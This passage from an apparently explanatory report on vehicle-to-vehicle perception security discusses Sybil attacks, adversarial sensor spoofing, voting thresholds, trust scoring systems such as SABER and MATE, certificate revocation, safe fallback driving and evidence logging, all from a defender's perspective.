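All these limits depend on the number of false sources, but an attacker may be able to create several at once. Suppose a car takes a majority vote among three cameras that each have an independent 1% chance of missing a pedestrian. The vote will miss the pedestrian only about 0.03% of the time. If all three cameras run the same detection model, however, one poster designed to fool that model can make them all miss the pedestrian, so the designer should count them as one source. Other cars with the same model would also send false reports without being compromised, so adding their reports would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

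Using different types of sensor reduces this risk but does not remove it. Choi and colleagues cite attacks on camera and lidar data that succeeded even against systems combining several sensors.

An insider could also mount a Sybil attack, using its 20 valid certificates to pose as many different vehicles and outvote ten honest cars. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sybil-TraceGuard* that blocking one false identity achieves little because the attacker can switch to another. Their system looks for identities linked by movement, message rate and timing, and tries to identify the device behind them. In one example, it traced seven short-lived identities to the same attacker within five seconds.

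In four simulated attacks, the system correctly identified 95% to 100% of samples from the attacking vehicle and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of normal samples. A simpler neural network identified 97% of the attacker's samples in one of the attacks but wrongly flagged 18.5% of normal ones. A 0.2% error rate could still produce 2.4 false alarms a minute if a receiver assessed 100 honest cars every five seconds and its errors were independent. The simulated attackers had some unrealistic advantages that may have made them easier to detect. In one attack, they used a new certificate for every message, which a car with 20 certificates could do for only two seconds.

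A vehicle that receives a report about an area it cannot see may have no other source to check it against. Even if one honest vehicle can see the disputed object, the receiver has two conflicting reports and may be unable to decide between them, as Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026).

### Combining different sensors

A designer has to decide how many sources must agree before the car brakes. The table uses invented figures to show the trade-off. It assumes three independent sources that each miss a real obstacle 1% of the time and report a false one 0.1% of the time, and an attacker who completely controls one of them.

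| The car brakes if an obstacle appears in | Missed obstacle, no attack | Missed obstacle, one source attacked | False braking, no attack | False braking, one source attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 100% |
| At least two sources | 0.03% | 2% | 0.0003% | 0.2% |
| All three sources | 3% | 100% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |

If the car brakes whenever any one of its three sources reports an obstacle, an attacker who controls one source can always cause false braking. If all three must agree, the same attacker can always hide an obstacle. Requiring two sources to agree limits both risks, but an attacker who hides the obstacle from one source still raises the chance of missing it from 0.03% to 2%. If a single pattern fools two of the sources, this rule gives no protection.

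Diversity also has practical drawbacks. Extra sensors raise the car's price and need calibration, and running several different models takes more computing power and makes every software update harder to test.

### Limiting the influence of remote data

A car can use messages from other vehicles without giving them full control of the brakes. For example, it could brake gently in response to a message but require evidence from its own sensors before braking hard. Volkswagen's simulations of partial braking suggest a similar approach.

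Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second approaches a bend with a stopped vehicle beyond it. The car's sensors can detect the vehicle from 20 metres away, and the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. In the table, gentle braking means 2 metres per second squared, and the calculation ignores processing delays.

| Response to the message | True warning, 60 m away | True warning, 30 m away | False warning, 60 m away |
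|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Hits the vehicle at 32 km/h | Hits the vehicle at 32 km/h | No effect |
| Brake gently until own sensors confirm it | Stops 5 m short | Hits the vehicle at 23 km/h | Slows from 72 to 56 km/h |
| Brake hard immediately | Stops | Stops 5 m short | Brakes hard on an empty road |

Gentle braking is enough to prevent a crash when the warning comes early, and it is much less dangerous than hard braking if the message is false. But if a true warning comes late, a car limited to gentle braking will have a collision that it would have avoided by fully trusting the message. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing harder braking when several sources agree, provided the car can verify that they are independent.

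### Trust scores

A receiver can keep a reliability score for each sender. A simple score is (a + 1) / (a + b + 2), where a is the number of correct reports the sender has made and b is the number of false ones. Suppose a vehicle reports the same ten objects in each of ten frames and lies about the same one every time. Its 90 correct reports and ten false ones give it a score of 0.89, so it still looks reliable. If the receiver also scores the sender separately for each object, the score for the object it lies about is only 1/12, or 0.08.

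Liu, Wang and colleagues built a trust system, SABER, around this difference. It first looks for sender-object pairs with repeated disagreements. It then compares the sender's reports about that object with evidence from other vehicles, giving more weight to well-supported evidence. The sender's lowest score on any such object caps its overall score, so correct reports about other objects cannot make up for false reports about that one.

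They compared SABER with MATE, which Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) introduced in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*. MATE combines all of a sender's reports into one score. Both systems estimate what each vehicle can see, so they don't penalise a vehicle for failing to report an object behind a wall. The test used simulated scenes with three to five vehicles sharing finished detections. The attacker falsified one object for ten frames.

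| Attack | System | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden object | MATE | 97% | 14.5% |
| Hidden object | SABER | 90% | 3.5% |
| Invented object | MATE | 11% | 10.1% |
| Invented object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

A sender must not be able to support its own claims. When the researchers included each sender's reports in the evidence used to judge that sender, and kept the alarm threshold the same, SABER detected under 6% of attackers who hid an object and none who invented one.

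SABER's false alarms would still remove useful data. With three honest senders and independent errors, a 5.6% false-alarm rate means the car wrongly flags at least one of them in about one case in six. Detection also takes time. The detection rate for invented objects rose sharply only when attacks lasted ten frames instead of seven. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres in ten frames. Liu, Wang and colleagues do not guarantee detection of attacks that last one or two frames or keep switching targets.

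The attack that shifts a real car's reported position sideways by half a metre would probably also go undetected. SABER treats two boxes as the same object if their overlap is at least 30% of their combined area. For a car 2 metres wide, a half-metre sideways shift leaves an overlap of 60%, so the false report would count as agreement. A sender with a bad score can also change certificates and start again under a new identity.

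### Reporting and revoking a sender

Receivers have to report an attacker to a central authority to stop it from misleading one car after another. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) and ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) specify how. However, ETSI notes that the European certificate policy leaves its requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release, so Europe has not yet settled the rules for using these reports. The reports can cover only behaviour attributable to particular V2X services and messages, so a car could not use them to report an altered road sign.

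Road trials of misbehaviour detection have begun, but little has been published about how well it performs. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) describes an earlier project that tested on-board detection on the road but central analysis only in simulation. IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) reports that the institute and partners including Renault Ampere demonstrated a detection module on a real vehicle, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

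The authority also needs to guard against false reports, since an attacker with 20 identities could use them to accuse one honest car. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues propose using roadside cameras and radar as independent observers. If a car broadcasts an emergency-braking message but keeps moving, a roadside camera can detect the contradiction even if the message looks plausible. Such equipment is expensive and covers only selected places, such as junctions, and the authority must protect it from tampering.

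Once the authority decides to revoke a car, several organisations work together to identify its certificates, as Brecht and colleagues describe:

1. The misbehaviour authority asks the authority that issued the reported certificate for a code identifying the original request.
2. It sends the code to the registration authority, which blocks the car from obtaining new certificates without revealing which car it is.
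3. Two further authorities each supply a secret value, called a linkage seed.
4. The revocation list publishes both seeds, from which other vehicles can recognise all of the car's certificates from that period onwards.

This stops an attacker from switching to another of its 20 certificates, but only for vehicles that have received the latest list. A simpler method is to refuse the car new certificates and wait for the old ones to expire. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), this can take up to seven days if the car stores a week's supply, and three years if it stores three years' worth. Another method is to send the car a command to delete its own credentials, but according to *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (2018), an attacker who controls the car's incoming messages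 could block the command, so other vehicles still need the list.

Revocation can also punish an innocent owner. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) notes that the American system supports only permanent removal, although a car with a faulty sensor may need only a short suspension until someone repairs it. If authorities wrongly revoked one car in 10,000 each year, a fleet the size of Europe's 2.5 million equipped cars would lose 250 cars a year.

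### Falling back safely

When sources disagree and the car cannot tell which is false, it needs a fallback. The simplest is to ignore remote data and rely on its own sensors. The ROBOSAC tests showed that this can be much better than using corrupted data, but the car loses the benefit of cooperation.

The car can compensate by slowing down. In the bend example, it can see 20 metres ahead and brake at 8 metres per second squared, so the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

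√(2 × 8 × 20) = 17.9 metres per second

or 64 km/h. Below that speed, it can avoid a stationary vehicle whether the messages about it are true or false. Processing delays, a wet road or an oncoming vehicle would require a lower speed. At 64 km/h instead of 72, each kilometre takes about six seconds longer, so the cost is small if the car slows only where its view is limited.

Coming to a complete stop is riskier. Lamport and colleagues' generals retreat by default if an order fails to arrive, but a car has no default action that is safe everywhere. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. An attacker may also want the car to stop, as in the example from Choi and colleagues, and a fallback that stops the car after every disagreement would then help the attacker. Choi and colleagues observe that a car that tends to pass obstacles is harder to stop with one false object, because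 the attacker has to make several lanes appear blocked. But passing obstacles more readily is dangerous if the road really is blocked. They leave for future work how to redesign a car's states and transitions to resist such attacks.

A designer can make the fallback proportionate by having the car first stop using the disputed source, then increase its following distance and slow down, and come to a stop only when its own sensors no longer show a safe path. The car should also wait for a period of consistent data before trusting the source again, because otherwise an attacker could make it switch repeatedly between normal driving and fallback.

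### Keeping evidence

To tell an attack from an ordinary error after a false braking event, investigators need the original sensor data, the received messages with their signatures and certificates, the outputs of each processing stage and the software version. The signatures show which credentials the sender used, but not whether the owner or a hacker was in control.

Saved messages take up little storage. If a car receives 1,000 messages a second of 300 bytes each, it stores 18 megabytes a minute. A single camera with 2 million pixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 20 frames a second produces 7.2 gigabytes of uncompressed data a minute. Compression reduces this, but it can also remove the fine detail that investigators would need to reproduce an attack. A practical compromise is to overwrite the data continuously and keep the original images only from the seconds around hard braking, a collision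 or a serious discrepancy between sources.

Logs also record where the driver went and which vehicles were nearby, so they weaken the privacy that changing certificates is meant to provide. Encrypting the logs, restricting access to them and deleting them after a fixed period reduces the risk, but if that period is short, the evidence may be deleted before anyone suspects an attack.
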